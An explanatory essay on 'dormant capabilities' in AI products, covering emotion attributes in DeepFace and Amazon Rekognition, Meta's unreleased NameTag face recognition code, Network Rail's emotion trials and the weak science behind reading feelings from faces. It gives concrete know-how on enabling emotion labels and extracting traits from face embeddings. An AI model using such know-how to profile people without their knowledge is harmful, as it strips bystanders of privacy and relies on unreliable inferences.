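# Dormant capabilities in AI products and how to govern them

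## What is a dormant capability in an AI product?

Many AI products contain abilities that their makers do not use. Suppose a developer wants an app that estimates a customer's age from a photograph, and installs DeepFace, a free Python library that recognises faces and analyses their features. According to the library's download page, PyPI's *deepface*, its analyze function estimates age, gender, race and emotion. The emotion labels are angry, fear, neutral, sad, disgust, happy and surprise. The function makes all four estimates by default, at least in a third party's copy of the source code on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and code. Unless the developer requests only the age, the app will also estimate the customer's gender, race and emotion.

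Unlike DeepFace, Amazon's Rekognition leaves emotion labels off by default. Rekognition is an image-analysis service that Amazon rents out through its cloud business, AWS. A customer's program sends a picture to Amazon's servers and receives a description of each face. AWS's reference page for this request, *DetectFaces*, lists what always comes back: the position of the face, a confidence score, the pose, the image quality, and landmarks such as the eyes and mouth. Emotions come back only if the request includes the word EMOTIONS or ALL. An app that uses Rekognition to count faces could therefore get emotion labels by adding one word to its request. The only permission AWS names on the page covers the whole operation, so a program allowed to detect faces can also request emotion labels. Other suppliers take DeepFace's approach. In Zoho's *Face Analytics*, a commercial service, every attribute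 is on unless the developer turns it off.

Emotion inference means estimating a person's emotional state from signals such as face, voice, posture or text. Software can estimate wrongly, for example by labeling a face "sad" when the person is not sad.

### Three conditions

A dormant capability is something a shipped product can do, or could do after a small change, that its maker says is not in use. Activating it must take much less work than building it from scratch. Activation is any step that brings the capability into use, no matter who takes it or whether they intend to activate it.

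An app can have a capability before it has the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The DeepFace package is a file of about 300 kilobytes, far too small to hold its models. The emotion code in Hugging Face's copy checks for a file of weights and downloads it if it is missing. An app with this code has the capability because it fetches the weights automatically, and nobody has to write or train anything. A device with no weights file and no network connection lacks the capability until somebody copies the file onto it.

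A capability is not dormant in a product if the maker left it out of the finished program. Hammant (2019), in *some thoughts on toggles*, distinguishes build-time toggles, which decide what goes into a program, from run-time toggles, which ship with it. A maker who excludes emotion-inference code at build time still owns that code, but the customer's copy cannot run it. Similarly, a laptop with a camera does not have dormant emotion inference merely because its owner could install DeepFace with a one-line command, since nothing in the laptop as sold can infer emotions.

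Activating a dormant capability can still cost much less than starting afresh, as the cost condition requires, even though a free library can bring emotion inference to any camera with that one-line command. The model is often the cheap part. Starting afresh can also mean getting software onto thousands of machines, connecting it to their cameras and persuading a buyer to accept it. With a product already in place, that work is done.

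The definition relies on the maker's declaration because outsiders can rarely watch the code run. But a declaration can be false, or true only in a narrow sense. If the developer of the age app keeps DeepFace's default settings and shows only the age on screen, the emotion model still runs on every face and the app discards the labels. The emotion model is idle only if the app requests only the age from DeepFace. Engineers sometimes run code this way on purpose. arc42's *feature toggles*, an entry in a reference work for software architects, calls this "dark launching", in which new code runs in the live service and discards its output so that the team can check its performance before customers see it. Such a function is in use, even though a maker might call it unused, because each run produces an estimate about a real person.

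Silence is harder to classify, but the definitions in the European Union's AI Act help. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a *provider* as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A *deployer* is whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The company that sells the age app is its provider, and a shop that runs it at the till is a deployer. The *intended purpose* is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A 2026 amendment did not change these definitions, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

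A provider that never mentions emotions has not declared emotion inference unused, unless the product's stated purpose is narrow enough to exclude it, such as estimating age for alcohol sales.

The Act's category, the *emotion recognition system*, is narrower than emotion inference. It covers AI systems for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their *biometric data*, meaning personal data that results from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Guessing a customer's mood from the wording of an email is emotion inference, but it falls outside the category because the wording is not biometric data.

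### Four forms

A dormant capability can be **a finished function behind a feature flag**, a setting that turns a function in installed software on or off. The maker often controls this setting from its own servers. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, explains the mechanism through an imaginary team rewriting part of a town-planning game. The programmers keep the old routine, write the new one beside it, and add a check that runs the new routine if the flag is on and the old one if it is off. Separate code determines whether the flag is on. It can read a configuration file, use a value set in an administrator's control panel, or decide for each request, for instance by looking for a cookie that only staff have.

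The product ships with both the code that runs when a flag is on and the code that runs when it is off. A product with emotion inference behind a flag therefore contains the complete function, and whoever controls the flag, usually the maker's own staff, can activate it. Hodgson describes unfinished work shipped this way as "latent code which may never be turned on". Some flags also reserve premium features for customers who pay for them, so an employer on the basic plan can have a dormant capability that another employer, with the same software on a more expensive plan, uses every day.

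**A library function nobody calls** has no switch, but anyone who can edit the product's source code can activate it by adding a call to it or, with DeepFace, by adding the word "emotion" to a list. The product already contains the library's code, and either contains the model or can download it. With a hosted service such as Rekognition, the model stays on the supplier's computers, and the product contains only what it needs to call the service.

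The supplier's design determines how short the step is. Rekognition's IndexFaces operation adds faces to a searchable collection and, according to AWS's *FaceDetail*, can also return every facial attribute. A company that uses IndexFaces to enrol its staff for face recognition could request the emotion attribute in the same call. Rekognition's face search for stored video returns only the default attributes, so a developer using it would have to switch to another operation to get emotions.

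A dormant capability can be a skill of a general-purpose model that the product does not offer. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. A company might use such a model to build a customer-service assistant that only answers questions about deliveries. The same model may well be able to judge whether a customer sounds angry. That skill sits in the same weights that produce the delivery answers, with no function or file of its own, and the model's maker may never have specifically chosen to include it.

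A single sentence can be enough to activate this form of dormant capability. The company can add that sentence to the standing instructions it gives the model, and a customer or an employee may be able to type it, unless something blocks the request. More people can activate this form than any other.

**Information recoverable from an embedding.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input to a model, so that a program can compare it with other inputs. Face recognition systems depend on embeddings. One network, FaceNet, turns a face into 128 numbers, and another, ArcFace, into 512. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists. The system stores one list, called a template, for each person it enrols.

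*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) notes that a template encodes gender, age and ethnicity as well as identity, although nobody trained the network to predict those three traits. The product has no function that reports them. To extract them, someone has to train a classifier on templates from people whose gender or age they already know, then run it on everyone else's. The system's operator can do this, as can anyone who steals the templates or receives them from the operator. DeepFace's developer warns in the library's user guide (*deepface*, GitHub) that embeddings "carry sensitive information like fingerprints" and recommends encrypting them.

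This form fits the definition least well, because the information is present but the ability is unfinished. Whether it qualifies depends on how much work remains. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) studied what templates contain using a classifier only a few layers deep on top of ready-made embeddings, which is far less work than building a face recognition network. The study also needed thousands of labelled photographs. The cost condition holds if the maker already has such labels, but it is doubtful if someone would have to gather them from scratch.

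### Why makers ship abilities they do not use

Many dormant capabilities come from shared code. A library's author serves developers with different needs, and including everything is easier than guessing what each of them wants. Existing networks also make new functions easy to add. In the DeepFace library, the age, gender and race models all build on VGG-Face, one of its face recognition networks, through transfer learning, which means reusing a network trained for one task as the starting point for another. The emotion model is a separate small file. The chip maker NXP has taken it out of DeepFace and prepared a version for four of its own processors, where it sorts 48-by-48-pixel greyscale images into the same seven emotions.

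Teams mostly use feature flags to stage launches. They can turn a new function on for a random 1 percent of users, watch how the product behaves, and then extend it to everyone. They may also keep a finished function off until a marketing campaign. Hodgson thinks flags on unfinished work should generally last no more than a week or two, but flags for premium customers can stay for years. These longer-lived flags matter more to a buyer who wants to know what a product contains.

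Flags also let a maker sell one build in many markets. The arc42 entry mentions flags that depend on a user's country or plan. A maker could use such a flag to offer emotion inference in one country and withhold it in another.

None of this requires bad intent, and much of it is avoidable. In *Feature Flag*, Fowler advises teams to prefer small releases. If they must hide a partly built feature, he suggests building all of it except the button or menu item that leads to it, then adding that last. The ability is still in the product without the button, but activating it takes another small release rather than a change of setting. Fowler accepts release flags only where neither approach is possible. Build-time toggles, which keep code out of the product, have existed for decades. Unwanted skills from general training are harder to avoid, because a company that trains a model on a huge range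 of material does not choose each skill the model gains, and no build setting leaves out just the unwanted ones.

### Backdoors, flaws, dual use and function creep

A dormant capability differs from a backdoor, which is a concealed way into a system that lets someone get around its normal controls. A dormant capability need not be hidden. Amazon, for example, publishes the word that switches on emotion analysis. A dormant capability also differs from a software flaw, which is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its maker did not intend. DeepFace's emotion function works as its developer designed it. Somebody might use a backdoor or a flaw to activate a dormant capability, but fixing either one would not remove the capability.

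Dual use usually means that a technology suits both civilian and military purposes. Dormancy is a separate property because it depends on whether an ability is in use at all, not on the range of things people can do with it. An ability in full and open use can still be dual use.

The concept closest to dormant capability is function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) found that hundreds of publications a year used the term, although nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. It defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...", meaning that a system gradually comes to do something different in kind and people have grounds to object. Unlike dormancy, which is a condition, function creep is a process, and either can occur without the other.

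Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers, is an example of creep without a dormant capability. It was first used to determine which member state was responsible for an asylum application, and Celoria (2025), a lawyer who studies migration policy, was writing by 2017 that it had gone beyond that purpose. Campaigners at Privacy International had earlier accused the authorities, in *The EURODAC debate*, of breaking the promises they made when they collected the data. The authorities found new uses for existing records without activating an unused function. Conversely, an emotion function that stays off for the life of a product is dormant but involves no creep.

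In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz rejects the idea that creep is an exception, arguing that people build face recognition and similar systems in order to repurpose them. For example, an employer can take a system that controls who enters the premises and use it to track attendance or check for face masks. Kornweitz also argues that calling one use proper and another a deviation reflects the interests of whoever gets to define the purpose. If that is right, whether a capability counts as "unused" depends on the maker's account of what the product is for. This objection is weak for Rekognition, because AWS publishes twelve optional attributes by name and a request either includes emotions or does not. It is much stronger for a general-purpose model, because nobody could list all its capabilities.

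## How does an unused capability come into use?

In June 2026 a security researcher who uses the pseudonym Buchodi published an analysis of a face recognition system that Meta had built into its Meta AI phone app but not released. The app accompanies the company's Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses, and people have downloaded it more than 50 million times. Buchodi took the software apart and got the system to run, which shows how little can separate a dormant capability from one in use.

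### NameTag, the face recognition system in Meta's app

Meta's internal name for the system was NameTag. *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (Buchodi, 2026) examined version 273.0.0.21 of the Android app and found three models, totaling about 100 MB, that the phone had downloaded from Meta. SCRFD (3.4 MB) finds the faces in a picture. KPSAligner (117 KB) crops and aligns each one. SFace (96 MB) turns each cropped face into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. All three appear to follow published designs, though Meta's SFace is larger than the public version, which is about 40 MB and produces at most 512 numbers.

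Buchodi points out that models like these are weak evidence by themselves, since many apps detect faces just to frame or focus a picture. The database is better evidence. One of its tables holds people and their names, and another holds faces, each linked to a person. It also has a searchable index that accepts embeddings of exactly 2,048 numbers, the length SFace produces.

The index compares faces by cosine similarity, a standard measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For embeddings *a* and *b* it is

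(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₂₀₄₈b₂₀₄₈) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of *a*, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result runs from −1 to 1, and two photographs of the same person should score close to 1. The embedding that Buchodi measured had a length of 0.999999, so the app evidently scales each embedding to length 1. The division then makes no difference, and a comparison takes only 2,048 multiplications and a sum, which a phone can do almost instantly. When the app finds a match, it looks up the name of the person linked to that face.

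Buchodi ran the system twice by calling the app's own recognition code with a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault. In the first run, the index was empty, so the app found no match and showed no alert. It still saved the cropped face and its embedding in a folder called NameTagsPending. Files in that folder are unencrypted. They also survive a restart, so the app could identify the face later if a name arrived. Buchodi then added one embedding to the index and ran the system again. The phone displayed a notification, "Person recognized", with the text "Recognized Michel Foucault", and the app added nothing to the folder.

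The two runs show that the parts work together once somebody starts them. They do not measure accuracy, because an index with one face cannot be used to test how often the system would confuse two people. They also do not show that the system ever ran for ordinary users. On a normal account, the app gave no sign of the function, and the profile screen that the notification was meant to open was missing.

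Buchodi also saw no names or faces arrive from Meta. The database sits in a part of the app's storage that Meta can fill remotely, and WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, published the same day, described the database as configured to receive updates from the company. This is evidence that Meta can send data to the database, but not that it has done so. WIRED could not establish whose faces the system would recognise or who would create their profiles.

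The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, checked the findings separately using static analysis, which means reading a program's code without running it. EFF called the code "present and active, though not yet exposed to consumers", but static analysis can support only the first part of that claim. EFF also described a test in which a researcher added a face to the database from a computer and the glasses then detected that face when it came into view. That test would be more realistic than the one in Buchodi's write-up, in which a photograph was fed straight to the app, because it would use the camera on the glasses.

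NameTag was a dormant capability by the definition in the previous section, even though Meta still had to add a profile screen and, most importantly, supply the names and faces. The models were already on people's phones, and the matching, storage and alerts worked. The design resembles Fowler's advice to build everything except the button, but on a much larger scale.

### Meta's reply and the removal of the code

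Meta had been discussing the feature in public while it shipped parts of it. WIRED traced core components of NameTag to versions of the app from January 2026. In February, after The New York Times reported on internal plans for the feature, Meta said in a statement quoted by MacRumors (2026) that it was "still thinking through options". In March, three US senators wrote to ask the company how it would protect people who came into the glasses' view, according to EPIC's *Senators Demand Answers on Meta's Plans for Facial Recognition 'Smart' Glasses* (2026). In the questions EPIC lists, the senators did not ask whether the software was already on people's phones.

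After WIRED and Buchodi published their findings on June 4, Meta's vice president of communications, Andy Stone, dismissed questions about how the system worked, saying "the feature does not exist", WIRED reported. But another spokesperson, Ryan Daniels, called the findings "merely evidence" that Meta was exploring such features and said that "nothing has shipped to consumers and no final decision has been made", according to Android Authority's *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026). Daniels also said that Meta was not building a central face database and would be fully transparent about anything it released.

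Both spokesmen were describing what Meta offered, while the researchers were describing what the phone could do. Stone's sentence is defensible if a feature is something that customers can use. WIRED had reported that NameTag was not enabled, but according to Gizmodo's *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it*, Stone complained that readers had to wait until the fourth paragraph to learn this. Daniels's claim that nothing had shipped is harder to accept, because three face recognition models had reached consumers, even though no usable product had.

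Meta took the code out the next day. WIRED compared the versions and found that the June 5 release lacked the face recognition libraries, the code that ran the recognition process, the "Person recognized" alert and the folder for unidentified faces. According to EFF, the models and databases were gone as well. Only a label in an internal menu and a link to the missing profile screen remained. Meta did not say why it had removed the code or whether it had planned to before the story appeared. The following Monday, Stone told WIRED, "No final decision has been made on what to do here, if anything." Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) also carried the remark.

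Meta could remove the code quickly because it could use the same update system that had delivered it. It could also restore the code that way. Phones without the update would still have had the code.

Cox (2026), in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*, reported on a Meta patent published in August for a system, such as a pair of glasses, that would recognise people and assemble a highlight reel of the wearer's evening. Companies patent many things they never sell, so this is weak evidence that Meta plans to release NameTag.

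In September, two adults and their children filed a proposed class action in federal court in Illinois, alleging that Meta developed NameTag using photographs from Facebook and Instagram without consent (Kimery, 2026, *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*). This allegation does not depend on whether Meta ever switched NameTag on. The claims rest partly on the state's biometric privacy law. *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (Sumsub, 2026) reports that the complaint covers both users of Meta's services and people who never used them, and that it seeks damages and an injunction. The court had not certified the proposed classes when Sumsub published its summary on September 9.

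Meta never activated NameTag for the public, as far as anyone has shown, but Buchodi got it to recognise a face without access to Meta's servers. Dormant capabilities in other products have come into wider use, sometimes because someone other than the maker decided to activate them.

### An update from the maker

Google's Nest Secure, a home alarm system, went on sale in 2017. Its central unit, the Nest Guard, contained a keypad, a siren, a motion sensor and a microphone. In February 2019 Google announced that a software update would let the Guard work with Google Assistant, the company's voice-controlled helper. Owners wondered how the Guard would hear them, because the published specifications had never listed the microphone.

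That month, Google told Business Insider that it had never meant to keep the microphone secret and had left it out of the specifications by mistake. It said the microphone had never been on and would work only if the owner enabled it. The company had included it for possible later features, such as detecting the sound of breaking glass.

This explanation is plausible, since adding a cheap part at the factory costs far less than replacing devices in people's homes. It also means that Google had possible future uses in mind that it did not announce when it sold the product. A buyer in 2017 who did not want a microphone in the hallway could not have learned from the specifications that the product had one.

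Google's update made the microphone usable, and owners then decided whether to use Assistant. Owners had a real choice, but Google had chosen to give it to them. A maker that controls a device's software can usually send an update that starts a function without asking the owner, unless the hardware prevents it, for example with a physical switch that cuts the microphone's power.

With a feature flag, the maker can turn on a capability without sending an update, because each device picks up the new setting the next time it checks the maker's server. The app's version number stays the same, so a buyer who reviews each new release would have no release to review.

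### A setting changed by the customer

Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, turned on emotion inference in Amazon Rekognition, a service that leaves it off by default. *Amazon-Powered AI Cameras Used to Detect Emotions of Unwitting UK Train Passengers* (Burgess, 2024) describes documents that the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch obtained under freedom of information law. In one part of a wider set of trials, cameras near ticket barriers photographed passengers as they crossed a virtual line. Network Rail's system sent the pictures to Rekognition, which estimated the passengers' age range, sex and emotions. According to the documents, the results could help measure passenger satisfaction and increase revenue from advertising and shops.

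Somebody working on the trial must have added the one word needed to request emotion labels. Amazon did not have to approve this or send an update. The trial already needed the cameras and the connection to Rekognition to estimate age and sex, so inferring emotions added almost nothing to its cost.

The head of Purple Transform, a company that worked on the trials, said that the project had dropped this analysis during the tests and had stored no images. Even so, passengers had little chance of finding out about it at the time, because a camera that estimates age looks the same as one that also estimates mood. The two differ only in the text sent to and from Amazon's servers. The public learned of the analysis later, from paperwork.

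Amazon was better placed to notice customers using emotion labels, because every request passed through its systems. A supplier in that position can count how many customers ask for the labels, and can refuse to provide them. The developer of a library such as DeepFace, which runs on the customer's own machines, can't see these requests.

### A mistake that revives old code

Nobody at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, decided to activate the software that ruined the company. Knight used a router called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what happened next in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

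Power Peg originally used a counter that added up the shares bought or sold and stopped the function once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not test Power Peg afterwards, since nobody was using it. After the move, the function would no longer stop when an order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and the programmers reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the work.

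When the market opened on August 1, orders arrived with the flag on. Seven servers ran the new code, but the eighth still had the old code, in which the same flag activated Power Peg. That server began sending orders continuously. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million.

Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before trading began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

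The first attempted repair made the problem worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which left the old code on all eight, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those seven too. Undoing the most recent change is a sensible first response to most software failures, but it failed here because the fault was in code so old that staff were not thinking about it.

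Power Peg was ordinary trading software, not AI, and its losses mounted so fast because it was connected to a market. In an AI product, a function that everyone believed was off could start running the same way, when a team reuses the name of an old setting or an update reaches only some of the machines. An emotion model activated this way would cause no trading losses to attract attention, and might only fill an unrequested column in a database.

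### Intruders and courts

Vodafone Greece's phone network had a wiretapping function that the company did not use. Telephone switches commonly include one so that operators can carry out lawful interception. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) explains that Vodafone received the interception software in a 2003 upgrade of its Ericsson switches, but had not bought the separate management program that operators use to enter and track taps.

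Intruders, still unidentified when Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote, planted their own software in the switches and used it to operate the dormant function, which sent copies of their targets' calls to prepaid mobile phones. The roughly one hundred targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and senior ministers. The intruders had to write only the software that gave the wiretapping system instructions. A complete wiretapping system would have been much harder to fit into a working telephone exchange.

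The tapping began around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004 and went on until March 2005. Vodafone discovered it by accident, after an error in the intruders' January 2005 software update stopped some text messages from getting through. The investigation of those failures led Ericsson to the hidden code. Vodafone's decision not to buy the management program had not prevented the function from being used, and it left the company with no record of authorised taps to compare with what its switches were doing.

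A court can bring about a similar result with the maker's knowledge. In *The Company v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court in California considered an in-car assistance service with a stolen-vehicle recovery function that let operators open a phone line to the car and listen. The FBI had obtained orders requiring the company to use this function on a suspect's car so that agents could hear conversations inside.

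The company objected, and the appeals court ruled in its favour by two votes to one because the driver could not use the emergency service while the FBI was listening. The wiretapping statute required the company's help to interfere with the service as little as possible. The judges did not hold that a company may refuse to turn its own product into a listening device. A company whose system could transmit to the police and still answer emergency calls might well not have had the same protection.

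This case is a less clear example of a dormant capability than the Greek one, because the company advertised stolen-vehicle recovery and used it when cars went missing. But in the suspect's car, the function was idle until the order arrived. The company did not have to invent anything, which made the government's request much easier to comply with.

### Who decides, how fast it spreads and who notices

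| Route | Who decides | How fast it can spread | Who might notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's update or flag | The maker, sometimes with the owner's consent | Hours or days, across every connected device | Researchers who inspect the software, or customers if the maker announces it |
| Customer's setting | The customer's managers or developers | At once, within that customer's systems | The supplier, if the service runs on its servers |
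| Mistake | Nobody | Seconds, wherever the faulty version runs | Staff, if the effects are costly or visible |
| Intruder | An outsider | As far as the intruder's access reaches | Possibly nobody, until something breaks |
| Legal order | A court or agency, through the maker or operator | Usually one target at a time | The company, which may have to keep it secret |

A capability can reach the most people when its maker activates it. Network Rail could activate emotion inference only in its own trial, whereas Meta could in principle have released NameTag to millions of phones. Wide distribution also makes the maker's decision easier to discover, because anyone with a copy of the app can examine it. Buchodi and EFF could both check NameTag this way, but no outsider could have examined Network Rail's requests to Amazon.

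How long an activation goes unnoticed matters more than how fast it happens. Knight knew within minutes that something was wrong, because it was losing money. In Athens, the intruders listened for months, and the people whose calls they copied suffered no visible loss. Emotion inference is closer to the Athens case. A worker whose camera starts estimating their mood would feel no different, and any consequence, such as a poor rating, might arrive weeks later with no visible connection to the software.

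Disuse makes activation harder to notice or control. Knight did not test Power Peg after moving its counter, and Vodafone, which never meant to tap calls, had no program for tracking taps. Staff at both companies had good reason to ignore the function because it was off. A capability in daily use would have had people responsible for it and some record of its normal behaviour.

The routes also overlap. If a maker keeps a remote switch, an intruder who gets into its servers can use that switch, a court may be able to order the maker to use it, and an employee can set it wrongly. Meta said in June that it had made no final decision about NameTag, but Meta was only one of the parties who might have activated it.

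## Can software tell what people feel?

An employer who activates emotion inference might see the word "angry" beside a worker's face. The label could mean three things, each a stronger claim than the last. The first is that the software detected something like a lowered brow or a louder voice. The second is that it predicted the label people would choose if they saw the same face or heard the same voice. The third is that it identified what the worker feels. Software could get the first two right and still get the third wrong, because a worker with a lowered brow may only be squinting at a spreadsheet.

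The claim that software can detect facial movements is the easiest to support. Researchers describe these movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which divides them into numbered units without assigning emotions to them. Raising the inner eyebrows is unit 1, and lowering them is unit 4. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reported that software agreed with expert coders more than 90 percent of the time on posed, well-lit pictures taken from the front. In a 2017 contest between 38 algorithms on everyday pictures, accuracy fell below 83 percent, and a stricter score that counts both missed movements and false alarms stayed below 0.65 out of 1. Newer software has probably improved on this, but even perfect detection would not prove the other two claims.

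### What the training labels contain

To train an emotion classifier, a developer collects faces, attaches an emotion word to each, and adjusts the model until its outputs match the words. In many collections, the words come from raters who looked at the pictures. The model therefore learns to estimate

p(rater's label | face),

the probability that a rater would choose a given label for that face. The employer wants to know

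p(worker's emotion | face).

The software's probabilities match what people feel only if the raters guess correctly. More pictures and a larger model bring its output closer to the raters' guesses, but they do not correct the raters' mistakes, because training treats every guess as correct.

In datasets of posed expressions, each picture's label is the emotion the researcher asked the subject to show. If the researcher asks for fear, the subject makes a fearful face but need not be afraid, so the model learns how people perform fear on request.

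Many supposedly natural pictures are posed too. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, checked about 380 images from each of AffectNet and RAF-DB, two large collections of faces from the internet, and judged 46.5 percent of the AffectNet sample and 35.3 percent of the RAF-DB sample to be posed. They used rough rules. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks were not raised, although Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were not happy produced the raised-cheek smile on purpose. For other expressions, they looked for signs such as a familiar actor or a plain background. The percentages may not hold for the full collections, because Khan and Stinson sampled each emotion equally, whereas both collections contain far more happy faces than any other kind.

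A developer could instead ask people what they felt and train on the answers. Such data are rare, and people sometimes misjudge their feelings or cannot put them into words. But no instrument does better. Barrett and colleagues report that researchers have found no bodily measurement, or pattern of measurements, that repeatedly distinguishes one emotion from another. Blood pressure, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry. Any test of whether software identifies feelings therefore has to rely largely on what people report.

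### Basic emotion theory and its critics

The gap between labels and feelings would hardly matter if each emotion reliably produced its own expression, because recognising the expression would reveal the feeling. Basic emotion theory, which the American psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, comes close to this view. It holds that a few emotions, usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, have characteristic expressions that people everywhere share. DeepFace's seven labels are these six plus "neutral".

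A review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, describes Ekman's best-known evidence. He asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look in various situations, for example if their child had died. Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and the group reliably recognised expressions that Americans had posed. These results support the claim about labels but do not test the claim about feelings, since everyone was acting.

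Some critics doubt that facial expressions of emotion are universal. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception, and suggests that people learn from their culture how to interpret faces. Other critics doubt the link between expressions and feelings. Alan Fridlund, for example, proposed that expressions are social tools that show what people want to convey.

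Barrett and colleagues set aside the quarrel over Ekman's theory and asked whether the evidence justifies reading emotions from faces. They listed four requirements, here applied to anger and scowling:

- **Reliability:** people scowl in most episodes of anger.
- **Specificity:** people seldom scowl when they are not angry.
- **Generalisability:** both patterns hold in different situations and cultures.
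- **Validity:** the person really is in the emotional state that the scowl supposedly reveals.

Reliability alone is not enough to infer emotion from facial expressions. If everyone scowled when angry, but also when concentrating, a scowl would be weak evidence of anger. Studies almost never address validity, because that would require an independent way to know what someone feels.

The review covered adults, children, people in remote societies and people blind from birth. It concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for anyone to identify an emotion from a face. Recital 44 of the EU's AI Act raises the same concerns about reliability, specificity and generalisability.

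Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined the results of many studies to measure how reliably emotions occur with their predicted facial expressions. The average co-occurrence between an emotion and its full predicted expression was 0.13, and counting partial expressions raised it to 0.23. Barrett and colleagues, who used an earlier version of this analysis, describe co-occurrence as the proportion of emotional episodes in which the expression appeared. By that definition, the full expression appeared in about one episode in eight. The average correlation between how strongly people reported an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30.

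Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the association was as much as 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. They also argued that it would have been larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had not left out some relevant studies, such as those that compared the same person at different times.

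Both sides can be right, because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable evidence that emotions and expressions are connected, but it is a poor basis for judging individuals. If anger and scowling both follow bell curves with that correlation, about 60 percent of the people in the half of a group that scowls most would also be in the angrier half. Choosing people at random would give 50 percent.

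Even professional actors, whose job is to make emotions clear, do not consistently use the standard expressions for most emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions; the other kinds, including anger, did not.

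### Regularities across world regions

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020), published in *Nature*, provides the best evidence against treating expressions as mere local custom. The study covered 6 million public videos from 144 countries, which the researchers grouped into 12 regions. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) explains the method. Raters first labelled the expressions in a set of video clips, without training or definitions, because the researchers wanted an ordinary viewer's impression. A neural network learned to reproduce the labels, and the researchers kept the 16 expressions it recognised best. Other networks identified what each video was about, such as a wedding or a sporting event.

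The team then measured which expressions went with which contexts in each region. It first analyzed 3 million phone videos, using both the pictures and the text to identify the context. It then repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos, identifying the context only from titles and descriptions in case faces had influenced the earlier labels. In both sets, similar expressions appeared in similar situations. For example, expressions that viewers label as awe were more common in videos of fireworks, and those they label as triumph were more common at sporting events. About 70 percent of the associations in each region were shared around the world.

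Nobody asked the people in these videos how they felt. The study links expressions to situations, and the step from situation to feeling is an assumption. It is often a reasonable one, but a wedding guest may cry from joy or from grief over their own marriage. ZME Science reports that the raters were English speakers in India. Using the same labels everywhere made the regions comparable, but "triumph" was the raters' word for an expression, and the person in the video might have chosen a different one.

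*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* tested how people in six countries interpret facial expressions. It identified 28 patterns of facial movement that people in at least one country linked to particular emotion words. Twenty-one had the same or nearly the same meaning in all six countries, although the results for five of these were not statistically significant in Ethiopia. This is good evidence that software can learn labels many people would accept.

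One large study supports the claim about feelings more directly. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compared 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan with the emotions those people reported. It found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one emotional experience from another. Faces therefore carry information about feelings, at least across thousands of recordings. An employer needs to identify correctly what one worker feels at a particular time, which is harder.

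### Tests of commercial products

*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested eight products on 937 short videos. In about half, people posed the six basic emotions on instruction, and in the rest, students reacted to scenes from films and television. The products chose the expected label for 48 to 62 percent of the videos. Fourteen human observers averaged 72 percent, and random guessing among six labels would give about 17 percent.

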